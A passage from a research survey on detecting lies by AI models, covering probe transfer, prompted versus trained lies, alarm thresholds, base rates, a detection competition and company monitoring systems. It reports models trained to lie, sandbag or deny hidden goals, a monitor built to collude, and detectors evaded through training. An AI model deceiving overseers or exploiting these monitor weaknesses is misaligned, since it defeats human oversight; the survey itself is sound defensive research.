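Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of their lie types and tested them on the other half. The models learned to read a transcript and answer A or B to a question such as "Did you lie?", using about 5,000 examples per setting. AUROC on the types in the training data rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. Training for longer didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning, unlike training a linear probe, can change the computation throughout a network, so the simplicity of linear probes can't be the only reason that lie detectors transfer badly.

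Detectors transferred better between lies that looked similar. Those trained on one form of sycophancy did reasonably well on others. A detector trained on models falsely claiming they couldn't do an ASCII task worked on models that deliberately chose bad chess moves, but not on factual lies. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Most detectors missed deliberate underperformance unless they had been trained on it.

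Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the model may not have access to the reason for its answer. In one of their settings, the prompt contains examples in which a star marks the correct option. The model is then asked how best to record measurements of fish, picks a wrong option because it has a star, and justifies the choice by describing the benefits of graphs. If the computation that writes the explanation has no information about the star's effect, the model is inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one, and no amount of training would teach it to report that effect. As evidence, they point out that prompted models detected lies better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than about themselves. However, the third-person question may also have helped by taking the model out of its role, and nobody examined what the model computed.

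The other two explanations come from Smith and colleagues' objections, described earlier. Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, in which case a detector could learn to recognise only agreement with the user. Or the prompt may change what the model believes, and the detector may learn to recognise a change of context.

If either of the last two explanations is right, some of the labels are wrong, and a detector that found only real lies would score badly. But wrong labels don't excuse the fine-tuned detectors' poor results on unfamiliar types, because their score of 0.95 on familiar types shows that they had learned to reproduce the labels, including any wrong ones.

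Probes can also do worse on unfamiliar datasets. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B using Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' contrasting instructions. Three had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts from the same dataset, but the best probe reached only 0.722 on two new datasets pooled.

The best AUROC was 0.992 on AI Liar but only 0.706 on Roleplaying. In AI Liar, each honest and deceptive pair contains exactly the same answer and only the system prompt differs, as in the training data, whereas in Roleplaying the answers differ. Roleplaying supplied 742 of the 796 pooled examples, so it largely determined the pooled result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' own probe reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Bajwa and Poesio's use of a smaller model may therefore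 explain part of the drop, but they didn't test a larger one.

A probe's judgments can also reverse when it is applied to a new kind of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements. Ambiguous training labels can cause such a reversal, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals.

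A probe can score poorly on a new type of lie even when the activations contain usable information. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a Gemma 2 9B probe, trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default instructions, on ten deception datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. When the researchers trained a separate probe on part of each dataset, AUROC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. Those separate probes may have relied partly on quirks of each dataset, but the main difficulty seems to be choosing the right direction without examples from the new setting.

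### Prompted and trained lies

Most lies in these datasets come from models that a prompt has instructed or pressured to lie. Developers are more worried about a model that learned to lie during training. Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on prompted lies also catch lies learned in training.

They compared their own Did-You-Lie probe with three other detectors. The first was the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second was Unrelated Questions, a 2023 method by Pacchiardi and colleagues that trains a classifier on the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The third was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the conversation and the model's written reasoning.

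For the prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. They used 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and 64 that led the model to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. The trained lies came from their 13 test models. The researchers refitted both probes and the Unrelated Questions classifier for every test model, so changes in the model's activations since an earlier fit can't explain the results. The table shows medians.

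| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro reached 0.82 on the trained models, helped by the selection of test cases described earlier. The first probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance because the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two.

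The subject of the lies had also changed, from trivia to the model's own behaviour. To separate the effect of this change from that of training, Cooney and colleagues recreated the models that secretly assume the user's gender, using a prompt instead of training. Unrelated Questions and the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still had a balanced accuracy near chance, so they fail to detect lies about a hidden assumption even when it comes from a prompt. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained versions. Cooney and colleagues ran this check only on the gender behaviour.

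For prompted lies, detectors also did better on more capable models. Across 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. All the trained test models have 27 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether the same holds for trained lies.

### Why the FIBS probes did better

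Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on seven of these hidden behaviours, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The much larger FIBS training set may explain the gap, but the two evaluations also differ in other ways.

| | Did-You-Lie | Axial probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Answers about which country a city is in | 163,016 varied transcripts |
| Activations | One token at one layer | Every token of the last user and assistant messages, at six layers |
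| What it reads | A "yes" or "no" to an added question | The denial itself |
| Test models | Two versions of Qwen, averaged | The newer version only |

Comparison with Hollinsworth and colleagues' single-layer linear probes, also trained on FIBS, gives a rough estimate of how much the axial design contributes to the 0.19 gap. With the best of the four deeper layers, the design accounts for 0.09, which leaves at most about 0.11 for the training data and all other differences. With the worst layer, the design accounts for the whole gap. The median was 0.93 on questions released with the test models and 0.95 on new ones, so the source of the questions made little difference.

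The model's written reasoning is another possible explanation, because the axial probe scored 0.94 on conversations that still included it. The hidden-goals test described earlier removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question. The table compares average AUROCs for each group of behaviours.

| Hidden behaviour | Did-You-Lie | Axial, reasoning kept | Axial, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
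| Four AuditBench-style behaviours | About 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Assumes the user's gender | About 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Fails at mathematics in English | About 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Without the reasoning, the axial probe keeps its full advantage on the AuditBench-style behaviours but loses it on the gender models. This loss suggests that the probe was partly detecting the written admission, although the added question might also have lowered the score. On the mathematics model, the axial probe never had an advantage. The FIBS results are therefore good evidence that the probe transfers better to some trained lies, but not to all of them.

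How an auditor prompts the model also affects detection. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose on all eight test models, including from 0.81 to 0.93 on the model that assumes its user is a woman.

### More varied data and specialised probes

Training a detector on more kinds of lie seems to help most when the training data includes something close to the lies it will need to detect. This approach worked in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, where the training data covered every domain in the test. Results are weaker when the test uses types of lie missing from the training data. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several datasets didn't improve transfer to new types, and that most of the gain came within the first 400 examples. When Cooney and colleagues tried more varied instructions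 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. More FIBS data did improve detection of agents pursuing a secret task, though most of the gains were small.

Another approach is to train a separate probe for each type of lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* uses pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for 16 types, including bluffing, concealment and white lies. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson tells the truth about whether the company knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged this honest answer as deceptive, perhaps because a spokesperson would be expected to deny that the company knew. The probe for outright lies did not flag it.

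Over the ten datasets, the default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. Choosing the single best alternative on a small sample of labelled data raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test labels, which a developer facing an unknown lie wouldn't have. Part of the gain could also be due to chance, since it comes from picking the highest of 16 scores. When each dataset was split in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

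They also tested whether someone who knows the type of lie in advance could pick the right probe. On artificial datasets for each type, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only 8. Many of the probes gave very similar scores, so there are probably fewer than 16 distinct signals. Running several probes also gives an honest answer several chances to trigger an alarm. If ten probes each flagged a different 1% of honest answers, together they would flag 10%.

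### Restricting what the probe can use

A probe trained on all of a model's activations can combine a general sign of deception with patterns specific to its training set. Suppose one number in the activations measures concealment, another measures theatrical language, and the probe adds them. In role-play data, lies might score 2 + 3 = 5 and honest answers 0. In a new setting, a plainly worded lie scores 2 + 0 = 2 and a theatrical honest answer scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the probe gives the honest answer the higher deception score. If the probe used only the first number, the lie would score 2 and the honest answer 0, so the probe would rank them correctly.

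Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a way to make this kind of selection. They used Roleplaying as training data for Llama 3.1 8B probes and kept the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. For each component, a language model read the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. They then trained a probe on only the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs.

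The probe was tested on a simulated stock trader that hides insider trading and on a model that deliberately underperforms. For comparison, a search for the best components used labelled examples from each test dataset, which gives a rough upper limit on the method's performance.

| Test | All activations | 19 chosen components | Components chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
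| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

This is a large gain for the trader's report, and the method needed no labelled data from the new setting. Choosing the components that varied most, or that the original probe relied on most, worked much less well. The AUROC for underperformance, however, remained low. A third test, in which the trader denies the insider trading when questioned, was less informative because the ordinary probe already reached 0.874. All the results come from one model and one training dataset.

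Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, restrict the probe using characters that the model plays. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions $\mathbf{u}_1$, $\mathbf{u}_2$ and $\mathbf{u}_3$ along which the characters differed. A probe then sees only three numbers for each new answer:

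$$(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_1,\; \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_2,\; \mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{u}_3)$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the average activation over the answer. They did the same for sycophancy with characters such as a flatterer and a critic, and tested the method on five deception and five sycophancy datasets. AUROC improved for most pairs of different training and test datasets, with the largest gains where ordinary probes had transferred worst. It fell for some pairs that already worked well, including some where training and test data came from the same dataset. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between the two behaviours.

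The pattern was broadly similar on Llama 3 8B. But six of the ten test sets contained 40 examples or fewer, so the gain for any one pair is uncertain. Nobody has tried the method on trained test models like those of Cooney and colleagues, where better transfer would matter most.

### A test plan that holds out whole types of lie

A random split of examples puts the same types of lie in the training and test sets, so it can't show how well a detector works on a new type. The split should be by type, with similar types kept in the same set. Hopkins and colleagues' results suggest, for example, that all forms of sycophancy belong in one group and false claims of inability in another. If one form of sycophancy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the result will overstate how well the detector works on new types of lie.

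The researcher then leaves out one group at a time, trains on the others and tests on the missing one. It is also worth training a second detector on part of the missing group, to see how well a detector can do with examples of it. Invented results might look like this:

| Type left out | AUROC without training on it | AUROC after training on it | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.93 | 0.98 | The detector transfers |
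| False claims of inability | 0.58 | 0.97 | There is a usable signal, but the other types don't teach it |
| Invented explanations | 0.61 | 0.64 | The signal is weak or the labels are poor |

The first column averages 0.71, but the detector works on one type and barely works on the others, so it's better to report each type separately. The controls in the previous section still apply because a high score in the second column can also come from a shortcut.

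The researcher should choose the layer, probe design and threshold without using data from the held-out type. If those choices require data from an unfamiliar type, the researcher can set aside a second type for them.

Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to explain:

1. Reword the lies and honest answers from the original test set.
2. Test a type of lie that was absent from training, still using prompts to produce it.
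3. Use a prompt to produce the hidden behaviour of a trained test model.
4. Test the trained model itself, with its written reasoning and without it.

If performance drops at step 3, the behaviour is unfamiliar to the detector. If it drops only at step 4, training the model to lie has probably changed the signal, as seems to have happened to Did-You-Lie. The researcher should run these steps with the detector that will be used in practice, and separately report results for a version refitted on the test model.

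These tests cover only types of lie that the detector's developers have thought of. Cooney and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which one team builds lying models and another tries to catch them with an acceptable false-positive rate. The first team could also train its models to evade the detector, which Cooney and colleagues did not attempt in their study.

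## Setting a threshold and comparing with detectors that read only text

Even a detector that transfers well needs a threshold for triggering an action, such as a second check or a halt. The usefulness of its alarms depends on how rare lies are and whether honest answers still score as they did when the threshold was set, and AUROC takes neither into account.

### A good ranking and a poor alarm

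AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of a lie and an honest answer, but if a threshold must raise few false alarms, the share of lies it catches depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring honest answers. Suppose 5 of 100 honest answers score above every lie and the other 95 score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.95, yet any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of the honest answers catches no lies.

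A probe with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a probe that read the activations of a Qwen agent that had just received an injected instruction, and predicted whether the agent would carry it out. Its AUROC over single runs was 0.922. Gao then set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per case, where a case was up to ten attempts at the same task. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Choosing a probe by AUROC can also mean choosing the worse alarm. When Gao trained a probe for predicting refusals to perform well at low false-positive rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold for 10% false alarms, the share of refusals caught rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is exploratory because Gao had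 already seen the test data.

The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as one case. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this problem with a probe that detects when agents are about to leak information. A threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless calls to the model caught most leaking calls in development, but it also raised an alarm in a sizeable share of harmless episodes. When false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless episodes, the probe caught only about a third of the leaking episodes before the first leak. Cooney and colleagues found a similar mistake in an earlier probe's threshold, which counted tokens instead of replies.

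A strict limit also takes a lot of harmless examples to verify. Even if the threshold is the highest score among $m$ independent harmless cases, supporting a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$, with a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, requires

$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\delta$ = 5%, a 5% limit needs 59 cases and a 0.1% limit needs about 3,000. The cases must be independent, so ten replies from one conversation don't count as ten cases. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 cases, so Gao set no threshold for it.

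### How many alarms are real

On the easiest of their eight hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe caught 94% of lies at a 2% false-positive rate. If a detector did this well on ordinary traffic, and one statement in 1,000 were a lie, then in 100,000 statements it would catch 94 of the 100 lies but also flag 1,998 of the 99,900 honest statements. Only 94 of its 2,092 alarms, or about 4.5%, would be correct.

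In general, if $\pi$ is the share of statements that are lies, $r$ the share of lies caught and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows the same detector applied to 100,000 statements in three settings. The third setting might be an audit in which auditors question a suspect model about its goals.

| Lies | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Alarms that are real |
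|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 1 in 5 | 18,800 | 1,600 | 92% |

An alarm from this detector always multiplies the odds of a lie by 94/2 = 47. That is strong evidence, but if the odds start at 1 to 999, a lie is still unlikely after an alarm.

When lies are rare, catching more of them barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Catching all 100 would raise that share from 4.5% to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 48%. But a stricter threshold usually misses more lies. On the median hidden goal, the same probe caught only 40% even at a 2% false-positive rate. At that detection rate, about 2% of its alarms in the first row would be real.

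Nobody knows how often models lie in ordinary use, so an operator can't calculate this share exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same calculation for defences against deception and recommends reporting the result for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. For a lie detector, that could mean scoring only an agent's final report and its answers about failed tests.

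### When the threshold drifts

A threshold chosen on old data can stop working even if the detector ranks cases as well as before. Suppose four honest answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, two lies score 6 and 7, and the detector flags any score of 5 or more. If every score rises by 2, the lies still rank above the honest answers and the AUROC is still 1. But the detector now flags two of the four honest answers, so the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 50%.

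Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect for probes that detect harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed these shifts.

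A change in the inputs can do the same without any change to the model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI built a probe for cyber misuse, described in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). A threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless sessions flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of sessions from deployment and 19.3% of sessions from a security-testing firm. The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but the second is about twelve times the first.

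Shire and Kim returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons where they rescored the stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold. This method requires the stored prompts to be truly harmless. When an attacker's high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the set, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Setting a lie detector's threshold requires honest answers, and honesty is harder to verify than harmlessness. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, a random sample of traffic may be good enough for a 1% limit on false positives, because lies can make up at most a tenth of the answers above the threshold. With a 0.1% limit, all the answers above the threshold could be lies.

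### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs' open competition *Aletheia's Quest* compared detectors that use a model's internals with detectors that read only text. Nine independent teams made the datasets, and nineteen teams submitted detectors. One of these nineteen, from the research group EleutherAI, published an account of the results.

The suspects were Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, some fine-tuned to lie in different styles. In the text-only track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect more questions and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the other track, it could also use the suspect's activations and answer probabilities. The table shows AUROC on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

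| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' text judge | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.611 | 0.526 | 0.530 |
| Organisers' follow-up probe | 0.479 | 0.989 | 0.753 | 0.507 | 0.480 | 0.583 |
| Organisers' Did-You-Lie probe | 0.491 | 0.854 | 0.338 | 0.507 | 0.495 | 0.705 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.976 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
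| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.905 | 0.932 | 0.871 |

The organisers' probes ranged from nearly perfect to well below chance. One had an AUROC of 0.950 on Qwen's Iris data but a balanced accuracy of 0.635, so its threshold was in the wrong place. EleutherAI later ran five of its own linear probes on a wider set of deception data, and each one ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one dataset.

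Averaged over the six columns, EleutherAI's detector scored 0.945 with internal access and 0.926 from text alone. This small gap doesn't cleanly measure what activations add, because the version with internals added two signals to the text detector, and only one was an activation probe. For every reply, the detector asked the suspect whether the reply was honest, as if auditing another model, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". It used the activation probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claim to check. The gap was larger in balanced accuracy (0.890 against 0.832), so the extra signals may have mattered more for the final yes-or-no decision than for the ranking.

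On the last day, the SAIN team overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.97 and 0.95. These are all validation scores, and teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes, so some of the improvement probably comes from tuning to the two validation sets. The organisers planned to decide the final ranking on unreleased data.

EleutherAI's text detector worked largely by checking facts. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then listed the claims in that reply and decided whether it was honest or deceptive. Its instructions were to count any confident falsehood as deceptive. This rule suits lies like those in the competition's development data, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country, but it would also flag honest errors.

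### A judge that consults its own knowledge

Text can also reveal more than it seems to. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions five times each, and kept 60 that the model always got right and 60 that it always got wrong. EleutherAI then paired each of the 120 questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the rest, so its wording alone doesn't show whether it is true.

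Three judge models still separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. To find out how, the researchers removed the reply and asked Qwen 3.5 9B whether it knew the answer to the question. Its responses predicted the labels about as well as the judges did. Whether Qwen could answer the question correctly was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When the questions were split by whether Qwen said it knew the answer, the judges had no detectable ability to tell lies from honest denials within either group.

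The judges were apparently using their own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's, which works because language models learn from much the same text. When one of the two models didn't know the answer to a trivia question, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% across all the questions.

Al Zami and colleagues' knowledge direction, applied to activations on identical denials, had AUROCs of 0.585 to 0.840. Given this result, a judge that never saw the activations might have done about as well on those questions, although the data differ and the numbers aren't directly comparable. Any test built on identical replies needs that judge as a baseline.

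The stand-in fails when the judge and the suspect have different information. Developers may have removed a fact from the suspect, or the suspect may have information that a weaker judge lacks. The stand-in fails completely for facts about the suspect itself, such as whether it has a hidden goal. When a lying model and an honest one give the same denial to the same question, a detector that reads only those transcripts must give them the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5. The judges performed at chance in EleutherAI's control, where models denied something about themselves.

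### What reading activations adds

Lies that sound convincing in text are the strongest reason to read activations. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), FAR.AI's Deception Team trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having any such goal. The model denied the goal convincingly when a text monitor questioned it, though a monitor that saw enough physics answers could notice the pattern. The team also built a monitor that judged nearly all transcripts accurately but always passed its own transcripts about bioweapons. A linear probe can't collude in this way because it has no goals.

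Text monitors are also most useful when the model writes out its reasoning, and developers may not be able to count on that. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Activations can reveal some of what a model doesn't write. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a tool that translates activations into sentences showed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

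Probes also add little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced the output of a busy server by 4.8% when it shared the model's hardware, and by 0.6% when it had its own chip. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

Text monitors can draw on broad knowledge in unfamiliar cases and take the whole conversation into account. In Alfano and colleagues' paper, how they compared with a probe depended heavily on the test. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of individual harmful requests and actions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3 reading the text. However, the probe had trained on over a million labelled examples, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt. For whole sessions the two were nearly equal,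 at 94.1% and 92.6%. On single requests outside a longer session, the probe had the highest AUROC, but all three text monitors did better at false-positive rates below 10%. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes beat open-model text monitors on agents with a secret task, though the probes could also have picked up the instruction that assigned the task.

It's also unclear how much a probe gains from reading the activations the model had when it made its decision. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run. Others read the same model's activations as it processed an altered copy of the transcript, for example with the messages wrapped in different formatting.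 Using the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of these alternatives, though the benefit was larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed what the model did. So most of the signal seems to come from how the model reads the conversation, and a capable outside reader might recover part of that from the text.

### Probes in use at AI companies

Apart from the injection probes mentioned earlier, companies run activation probes mainly to detect misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a first stage that uses little compute to screen every exchange for attempts to get dangerous help, and a second stage that uses more compute but examines only the exchanges the first one flags. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a closer look, not a refusal. Linear probes improved the system when Anthropic combined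 them with separate classifiers. Google DeepMind also studied probes as a low-compute way to monitor misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), and Shire and Kim note that its findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is closer to lie detection. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations at every token the model generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alarms, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity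 it monitors, so the whole system can require a lot of computing power even if the probe requires little. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by October the probes were "layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the case, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

These monitors target harmful actions. An agent that hides what it did may well trigger them, but their success wouldn't show that a probe can recognise a lie. No company appears to have published results for a dedicated lie detector on live traffic.

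### What an alarm can justify

If fewer than one in twenty alarms is correct, an alarm can justify a quick check but not an accusation. The right check depends on what the detector is for.

For a retrieved document, the system should check the source and date. Until that check settles which claim is right, the model can give both claims with their dates. If a user asks for the capital of Equatorial Guinea, answering "Malabo, or Ciudad de la Paz according to a 2026 report" is more helpful than filtering out the report.

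When the alarm suggests that a user has talked the model into something, the system can ask the same question in neutral terms in a fresh conversation. If the answer differs, it can then look for a source, since the user may have been right. For an injected instruction, the system can hold only the action in that instruction, such as forwarding an email, and ask the user to confirm it.

Asking again also helps with suspected lies by the model and can make human review practical. In the first example above, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the 2,092 alarms needs 174 hours. Suppose 80% of the real lies and only 5% of the false alarms are still flagged after a neutral second question. That leaves about 75 lies and 100 false alarms, so 43% of the remaining cases are real lies and the review takes about 15 hours. The estimate is optimistic if both checks tend to fail on the same answers.

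However, a model trained to deny a hidden goal will probably deny it in a fresh conversation too, so a consistent answer shouldn't clear an alarm about the model's own goals or actions. Those alarms should go to a person who can compare the model's statements with its logs and test its behaviour. If the next action can't be undone, a pause like OpenAI's makes sense while that person investigates, provided such alarms are rare enough for someone to respond to each.

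FAR.AI's *Avoiding AI Deception* found that training a model against a detector can lead the model either to become honest or to evade the detector, so such training can make the detector unreliable.
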